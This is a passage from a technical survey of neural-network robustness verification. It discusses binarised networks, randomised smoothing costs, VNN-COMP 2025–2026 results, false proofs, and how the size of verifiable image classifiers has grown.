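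Suppose a neuron has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is at least 1. This is the same as requiring at least two of three conditions to hold: x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. A SAT solver can be modified to handle such rules directly. If x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, at most one condition can hold, so the solver can set the output to 0 without considering x₂. This change made the solver more than a hundred times as fast as the unmodified version.

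The rules for the network are the same for every image, whereas a MILP verifier computes new bounds for each one. The table shows the difference for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Networks of the same size have the same layers.

| Network | Build time | Solve time | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable ReLUs, small | 53 s | 13.5 s | 61.1% | 45.9% |
| Stable ReLUs, large | 336 s | 29.9 s | 61.4% | 41.4% |
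| Binarised, small | 0.026 s | 0.0013 s | 46.6% | 26.1% |
| Binarised, large | 0.165 s | 0.0097 s | 47.4% | 30.5% |

At these speeds, verifying 10,000 images takes under five minutes for the small binarised network and more than seven days for the small network with stable ReLUs. But the binarised network classifies fewer unaltered images correctly and is robust on far fewer. No verification run on the binarised network reached the time limit, so 26.1 per cent is its true robust accuracy on the test set.

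To make verification fast, Jia and Rinard had to train their binarised networks to set most weights to zero as well. For convolutional networks, the solving time also depended on how the zeros were distributed across layers. On MNIST, two small networks had similar overall shares of zero weights, 81 and 84 per cent. The solver took an average of 756 seconds per image on the first, where 16 and 40 per cent of the weights in the two convolutional layers were zero, and 0.002 seconds on the second, where the shares were 91 and 90 per cent. A convolutional layer reuses each weight at every position, so removing one weight there simplifies many neurons.

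Larger networks also needed a penalty on high thresholds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this reduced the average solve time for the large network from 206 to 0.009 seconds, but its standard accuracy fell from 54 to 35 per cent.

In an earlier version of the paper, the small network at 2/255 had a verified accuracy of only 13.5 per cent, with a solve time of 0.0019 seconds. The attack used in training missed too many errors, and a better one in the later version almost doubled this accuracy. For the large networks, Jia and Rinard also ran the verifier during training to find counterexamples for images on which the attack had repeatedly failed. At 8/255, this raised the verified accuracy from 20.1 to 22.6 per cent.

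Binarised networks also avoid the rounding problem from the first section. Their hidden layers use only integer counting, so a proof holds on any correct implementation. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) test such networks on MNIST and an aircraft collision-avoidance controller, and suggest that faster verification may justify the greater difficulty of training. That may be true for a small controller, but the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is hard to justify.

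### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the proof with a vote, in which the classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the class predicted most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) established the standard guarantee for this smoothed classifier, with noise drawn separately for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

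Suppose the true probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to class A is p, and p is more than ½. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every image within a distance R of the original, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. R limits the change to the image as a whole, as the radius ρ does in the SDP-CROWN experiments.

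The formula is easiest to understand for a network with a flat boundary between class A and everything else. If the image lies at a distance t from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability p = Φ(t/σ). An attacker has to move the image by t, which equals σ × Φ⁻¹(p), before half the copies are on the wrong side. A flat boundary is the worst case for a given p, so the formula holds for any network. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of layers or ReLUs, because the program runs the network without analysing its structure.

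The exact value of p is unknown, so the program estimates it by sampling. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to image fingerprints, sets out the usual procedure in two stages:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies and choose the most frequent class.
2. Classify a much larger number of new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p from this count.
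4. If the bound is above ½, use it in place of p to calculate R. Otherwise, give no certificate.

The second stage needs new copies because a class may have received the most votes in the first stage partly by luck, and reusing those votes would bias the estimate of p upward.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and 99,000 of 100,000 copies receive the label "cat". With a failure probability of 0.001, the lower bound on p is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is about 1.15.

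The failure probability applies to each image separately, so if a developer certifies 50,000 images, up to about 50 of the confidence bounds could be wrong. To be 99.9 per cent sure that every bound is right, the developer can reduce the failure probability per image to 0.001/50,000. This takes no extra samples and reduces the radius only slightly, from 1.91 to 1.79 if all 100,000 copies agree.

The simple formula treats all the rival classes as one. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that it fails when p is below ½, even if A is clearly the most likely class. A more general version also uses the probability q of the runner-up:

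R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

If p is 0.6, q is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, this gives 0.38 instead of 0.13. But the program must also find an upper bound on q.

### The cost of 100,000 samples

Each noisy copy takes one forward pass, so certifying an image with 100,000 copies takes 100,000F. This is ten times the estimate for linear bounds in the previous section, and about as much computation as 1,700 branch-and-bound subproblems. Unlike branch and bound, smoothing requires an amount of computation that is known in advance.

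The total is still large for a full test set. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 50,000 validation images. Certifying all of them costs

100,000 × 50,000 = 5 billion F

Training for 90 epochs on the 1.28 million training images costs

3 × 1.28 million × 90 = 346 million F

Certification therefore takes about 14 times as much computation as training. Certifying about 3,500 images would take as much computation as training. For CIFAR-10, certifying 10,000 images takes 42 times as much computation as the 160-epoch training run in the previous section.

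In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) timed standard smoothing on an A100 GPU. With 100,000 samples, it took 9.8 seconds per image for a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds for a transformer, a different type of network, on ImageNet. At those speeds, certifying the full sets would take 27 hours for CIFAR-10 and 71 days for ImageNet.

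Researchers therefore usually certify a few hundred images. Certifying 500 ImageNet images takes about 17 hours on the same GPU, or a seventh of the computation used for training. If half of them are certified at some radius, the estimate for the full set has a margin of error of about four percentage points. That is accurate enough to show large differences between methods, but not small ones.

### Using fewer samples

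The number of samples limits the radius even if every copy gets the same label, because a finite sample can't show that p is exactly 1. The table gives the largest possible radius for σ = 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.001.

| Samples | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

Extra samples make less difference for images that the network classifies less consistently. If it assigns 80 per cent of the copies to the winning class, the certified radius is about 0.35 with 1,000 samples and 0.41 with 100,000. A developer who needs only a small radius can use far fewer samples. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives approximate formulas for the radius lost by using fewer samples, so that a developer can choose the number in advance.

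*RRISE* (2026) describes several other ways to reduce sampling. Some methods stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence bound and stopping when it looks favourable would invalidate it, so these methods use bounds that hold simultaneously for every sample count. In tests by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, one such method reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy. Even after this fivefold reduction, certifying all the ImageNet images would take nearly three times as much computation as training.

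Other methods use fewer samples for easy images, or reuse results after a small change to the network. Another method trains a second network to predict the vote counts. Predicting them took only 0.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but the predictions have no formal guarantee. Preparing the training data also took at least 180 hours, long enough for ordinary smoothing to certify about 66,000 CIFAR-10 images.

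Lin, Mazumder and colleagues propose replacing the noisy forward passes with an approximation. Their method treats most of the network as linear near the original image, calculates how noise would affect the scores, and then samples from the resulting distribution. It took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, it reduced the time for one network from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

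The accuracy results make it doubtful that this method certifies the smoothed classifier. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing classified and certified only 8.4 per cent of the images correctly, even at radius zero. The reported figure for the new method was 85.4 per cent. If the network misclassifies most noisy copies, a high certified accuracy can't be right for the classifier that votes over those copies. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but not the error of the approximation. That error could be large, since noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28, far outside the region where a network is close to linear.

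### What a smoothing certificate covers

A smoothing certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies and does not cover the original network's answer on a single image. The developer can deploy the smoothed classifier instead, but then every prediction needs many forward passes. A vote over 1,000 copies takes 1,000F, whereas a network verified by branch and bound needs only F per prediction. However, smoothing can certify each new photograph as it arrives, with a known amount of computation. This is much harder with branch and bound, which may reach its time limit.

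The network also has to work well on noisy images, so developers usually train it on them. This adds very little computation because each training image only needs some random noise. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, training on noisy images raised the certified accuracy of ordinary smoothing at radius zero from 8.4 to 63.4 per cent. But this training makes it harder for the network to recognise unaltered images, and existing networks trained without noise usually have to be retrained before smoothing can certify them.

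Smoothing is also less suitable for per-pixel limits. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 2/255, the image moves a distance of about 0.43. Ordinary smoothing with noise training certified 41.4 per cent of the images at a radius of 0.5, which covers this case. The best certified training methods verified more than 64 per cent at 2/255. A smaller σ would probably improve smoothing's result, so the real gap may be narrower.

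The difference grows with the size of the image. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a per-pixel change of 2/255 can move it by about 3.0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the largest possible certified radius is 1.91, so smoothing couldn't certify any image at this per-pixel limit. Doubling σ would double the largest possible radius, but the network would have to recognise much noisier images.

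Some verification tools now also offer statistical guarantees. According to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, NNV has a mode based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of outputs to estimate a range that will contain new outputs with a chosen probability. This mode can handle larger networks and inputs than NNV's exact methods. But a range that contains 99.9 per cent of outputs can still miss an adversarial example, because attackers look for the rare inputs that a random sample is unlikely to include.

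## How large a convolutional network can be verified

The best evidence on the current size limit comes from VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition held since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines, so the results are easier to compare than running times from separate papers.

The competition's rules were almost the same in 2025 and 2026. Tools ran on machines of equal cost, and each benchmark's total time limit was capped at six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 had total limits of 11.5 and 15 hours. A proof that takes 99 seconds earns as many points as one that takes one second. Kaulen and colleagues report that seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks for 2026.

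α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent. That is a poor guide to its performance on image classifiers, because almost a third of the instances involve small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters.

### Results on convolutional networks

The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on six benchmarks with convolutional networks. The time limit is an average per instance.

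| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Time limit | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
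| Traffic signs, binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 8 min | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks are ResNets (residual networks) with 17 or 19 convolutional layers. They were trained with CROWN bounds, which makes them easier to verify. However, the α,β-CROWN team, which supplied both benchmarks, removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, so the remaining images are harder than average. The team kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18 per cent of the CIFAR-100 set, to catch tools that return false proofs.

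On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN found most of its counterexamples in just over a second, while many of its proofs took 20 to 35 seconds. Vibecheck, which came second overall, solved one more instance than the winner on TinyImageNet and two fewer on CIFAR-100.

The traffic-sign networks have far fewer parameters than VGG-16, yet no tool proved any property on them. At least 36 of the 45 properties were false, so these networks are not very robust. They are binarised, like Jia and Rinard's networks in the previous section, but binarising a network makes it easy to verify only with suitable training and a specialised solver.

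### The VGG-16 result

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but most of its parameters add little to the difficulty of verification. Its first fully connected layer connects 25,088 inputs to 4,096 neurons, so it has about 103 million weights, three quarters of the network's parameters. The fully connected layers together have only 8,192 ReLUs. The 13 convolutional layers have about 15 million parameters and 13.5 million ReLUs.

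The 103 million weights take up memory and make each bound slower to compute, but only unstable ReLUs create extra cases. The number of unstable ReLUs depends on the input set.

The input sets in this benchmark range from a change to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values in the image. If one pixel changes, a 3-by-3 filter in the first layer covers it at only nine positions. With 64 filters, at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs receive a different input, and at most 1,600 do in the second layer. Every other ReLU in these layers is stable, however large the change. The affected region keeps growing in later layers, but the verifier starts with far fewer ReLUs to analyze than the network contains.

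α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, including those in which every value can change. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. NNV and nnenum also entered this benchmark but solved none of it.

This is an achievement because the tools had to compute valid bounds through 13 convolutional layers and several pooling layers at full ImageNet resolution. But Ladner and colleagues don't state the perturbation radii. If the radius is small enough, almost every ReLU is stable even when all 150,528 input values change, and linear bounds may be enough to prove robustness. The result therefore doesn't show that VGG-16 is robust at a radius such as 2/255, or that a verifier could prove it.

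### What predicts difficulty better than size

The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide than the number of parameters, and it is possible to change one without changing what the network computes. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is stable and simply outputs z. The network could compute the same value as

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

Both of these new ReLUs are unstable, because z − 2 ranges from −1 to 1. The network's output is unchanged for every image, but the verifier now has two ReLUs to approximate or split where it had none.

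A tool called ReluSplitter makes changes of this kind to make existing benchmarks harder. Its 2026 benchmark mixes original networks with modified ones, which have three times the time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances. Bright, a newer branch-and-bound tool, solved 68 per cent, and SuperSimple, which uses only an attack and linear bounds, solved 43 per cent.

The size of the allowed input change also affects how large a network can be verified. Some MetaRoom networks have almost twice as many parameters as the largest CIFAR-100 network, but α,β-CROWN left only one of 100 instances undecided. The input sets in this benchmark come from tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, so each pixel can change only slightly and few ReLUs are likely to be unstable.

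A network with few inputs can be easy to verify even if it is large. The cGAN networks generate an image from five numbers and then estimate the distance to a vehicle in that image. They have up to 68 million parameters, but the verifier can split the ranges of the five inputs instead of splitting ReLUs. Similarly, α,β-CROWN solved all 32 instances for two-level lattice networks, which have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters.

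The number of inputs that can change is a more useful measure than the total number of inputs. In one aircraft-maintenance benchmark, the convolutional networks take 400 to 800 sensor values, but only 2 to 16 of them can vary under the robustness properties. Seven of the 13 tools solved every instance in that benchmark.

How a network is trained can have a larger effect than any of these. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen supplied a benchmark based on six networks trained with MTL-IBP, one of the certified training methods in the previous section. He first ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional design, and the wide version has more filters in each layer.

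| Data set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

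Widening the network more than doubled the share of timeouts at a radius of 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. There were also fewer timeouts at the larger radius, even though increasing the radius for the same network causes more of them. This is probably because training for 8/255 usually gives the verified loss much more weight, which tightens the bounds but also lowers standard accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

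The wide network at 2/255 has a lower verified accuracy than the narrower one, but it may not be less robust. If every image on which α,β-CROWN timed out were robust, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.6 per cent, compared with at most 72.6 per cent for the narrower network.

Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a major bottleneck for further progress on networks of this kind. For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 instances of varying difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck 33.

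### Wrong answers

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample with a single forward pass, but the competition has no such check for a proof. A tool that reports a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same property.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine but not on another. Suppose the margin on some image is −0.0000003 on the team's hardware but +0.0000002 on the organisers' because the two round differently. Under a strict check, the organisers reject this counterexample, and a tool that returned "proved" for the same property keeps its points.

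The organisers therefore scored the 2025 results twice, once with a strict check and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | Incorrect results, strict check | Incorrect results, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no incorrect results under either check. The numbers rise in the last column because the tolerance makes more counterexamples valid, and each of these can contradict another tool's proof. But the tolerance also changes the question, since a property that holds exactly may fail if the constraints are slightly looser.

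Under the organisers' compromise for 2026, a counterexample must meet the input limits exactly. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against other tools. This rule is sensible for scoring, although borderline cases still depend on the organisers' software and hardware.

SobolBox samples the input set, searches for extreme outputs and returns "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound. It still got full marks on two benchmarks in 2026 because its unproven answers there were correct.

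SoundnessBench tests for false proofs using networks built to have counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. In the 2025 version, every instance had one, so any claim of a proof probably meant the verifier had a bug. The 2026 version also includes properties that several tools proved, so a tool can't do well by always giving the same answer. α,β-CROWN took less than a second for each of its 14 proofs, but at least 20 seconds for each of the 45 counterexamples it found. It had one incorrect result, its only one in the main track. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results, all on properties for which another tool had found a valid counterexample.

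Another benchmark uses the link between verification and 3-SAT described in the second section. It converts 100 random formulas into ReLU networks, half from formulas known to have a solution and half from formulas known to have none. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 correctly. Another tool, SuperSimple, gave 14 incorrect results.

Most benchmarks have no known answers, which makes some results hard to interpret. One benchmark contains two small vision transformers, and its developers removed nearly all the images with counterexamples. ACT returned "proved" for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN, the next best tool, did so for 123. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, but some of its 200 proofs could well be wrong, since it solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances and had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The scores can't show which is true,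 because false proofs go unnoticed when no tool has a counterexample.

The totals for incorrect results also mix different kinds of error. Agate had 955 in 2026, largely because a last-minute bug damaged the counterexamples it wrote out, which is much less dangerous than a false proof. Vibecheck had none, even though its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. This is encouraging, but it shows only that no other tool contradicted Vibecheck with a valid counterexample.

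### Proofs that another program can check

A better safeguard would be for verifiers to output proofs that a small, separate program could check. Both competition reports list this as a long-term goal.

The written proof for branch and bound could list the final subproblems, along with the slopes and multipliers that give each one a positive bound. The checker would confirm that the subproblems cover every case, then compute each bound once. It wouldn't need to search for good slopes or decide which ReLU to split.

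Checking a proof would take less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to find it, by a rough estimate. The proof in the earlier cost estimate had 400,000 subproblems and took 24 million F to find. About half of these are final subproblems, so checking them would take around 200,000F, plus 10,000F for the bounds on the intermediate neurons. If more careful arithmetic made the checker ten times slower, checking would still take less than a tenth as much computation as finding the proof.

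Storage could be a bigger problem. With 10,000 unstable neurons and 4 bytes for each slope, one final subproblem needs 40 kilobytes, so 200,000 subproblems need 8 gigabytes for a single image. Saving this data during the run could also slow the verifier down. Shortcuts such as cutting planes and learned clauses need their own justification in the written proof.

The checker must also deal with rounding. If a GPU computes a bound of 0.000001 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the exact value may be negative. The checker could track the largest possible rounding error or use exact fractions, but exact fractions are much slower, so Katz and colleagues avoided them in Reluplex. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but this doesn't protect against bugs elsewhere in the program.

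### How to read a claim about size

Finding a counterexample counts as solving an instance, so a tool can solve 80 per cent of instances on a large network with few proofs or none. α,β-CROWN solved 80 per cent of the instances on both the traffic-sign and CIFAR-100 benchmarks. All of the solved traffic-sign instances were counterexamples, while about four fifths of the solved CIFAR-100 instances were proofs.

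The reported figure also depends on which images the researchers removed. Suppose linear bounds can verify 60 per cent of a test set, and a benchmark leaves those images out. A tool that verifies 64 per cent of the rest can verify about 86 per cent of the full set, so the reported figure makes the tool look worse than it is. Removing images with known counterexamples makes it look better than it is. Neither figure is the network's verified accuracy, which is measured over every test image.

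If researchers report only an average time, the reader also needs the number of timeouts and the time limit to interpret it. Timeouts also limit what the reader can conclude from a verified accuracy, as with the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255.

A verification result should state the unit of its robustness radius and which inputs can change. "Robust to 8/255" could mean that 8/255 limits the change to each pixel value or to the image as a whole. A "verified" VGG-16 could have been verified only for changes to a single pixel.

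The training method helps to show whether a verification result would carry over to other networks. A proof for a network with certified training is valid, but it is weak evidence that the verifier can handle an ordinary network of the same size. Low standard accuracy, as in Tjeng and colleagues' residual network, is a warning sign that the result may not carry over.

Comparing a tool with a simple baseline shows whether a benchmark was difficult. SuperSimple, a baseline that does no branching, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 main-track instances (46 per cent) in 2026. It solved 149 of 150 instances on a malware-classification benchmark with convolutional networks, so a high score on that benchmark is unremarkable. It proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, as expected after the filtering, though its lack of a GPU may also have contributed.

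The word "verified" may refer to a statistical guarantee, as in the sampling modes of NNV and its Python successor, n2v. In 2026, NNV returned "verified" for 93 CIFAR-100 instances and 80 TinyImageNet instances. The published totals don't separate sampling results from ordinary proofs, so they don't show how many of the 173 instances NNV proved.

### Growth since 2017

The table lists some of the largest networks that researchers have verified since 2017. The count of 13.6 million ReLUs follows from the layer sizes of VGG-16.

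| Year | Verifier | Network | ReLUs | Allowed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Reluplex | Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | Ranges of five inputs |
| 2017 | Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier | CIFAR-10 residual network | 107,496 | All 3,072 values, by up to 8/255 |
| 2020 | NNV | VGG-16 | 13.6 million | Small sets based on known attacks |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | VGG-16 | 13.6 million | One value to all 150,528, radii not stated |

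The number of ReLUs has grown by a factor of about 45,000 since Reluplex, but this exaggerates the progress because the input sets are so different. The aircraft networks allow a fairer comparison because the competition still includes them, with 186 instances. Their original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them. Faster hardware explains part of this improvement.

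The largest image classifiers in the competition have not grown recently. VGG-16 and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks all date from the 2022 edition.

Brundage and colleagues wrote in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that the models people use in practice were too large for the verification techniques of the time. This is no longer true of every model. Four tools can now prove at least some properties of VGG-16, which was a widely used image classifier. α,β-CROWN can also verify a small object detector that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. For 66 of 72 images, it proved that at least one of the detector's boxes would still find the right object after any allowed change to the image.

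The statement still holds for most image models in ordinary use. The larger of the CIFAR-100 networks has almost the same layers as ResNet-18, a standard small classifier, but at most 3.8 million parameters instead of about 11 million. It takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas ImageNet classifiers usually take 224 by 224, about 49 times as many input values. ResNet-50, a common choice for ImageNet, has about 25 million parameters, far fewer than VGG-16, but it may be no easier to verify, because it has many more layers in which the bounds can loosen.

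The gap is wider for vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications. The two transformers in the competition have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and only two or three layers, and their developers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. ViT-Base, an ordinary mid-sized vision transformer, has about 86 million parameters, more than 1,000 times as many. Even on these small networks, with a radius of only 1/255, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances undecided.
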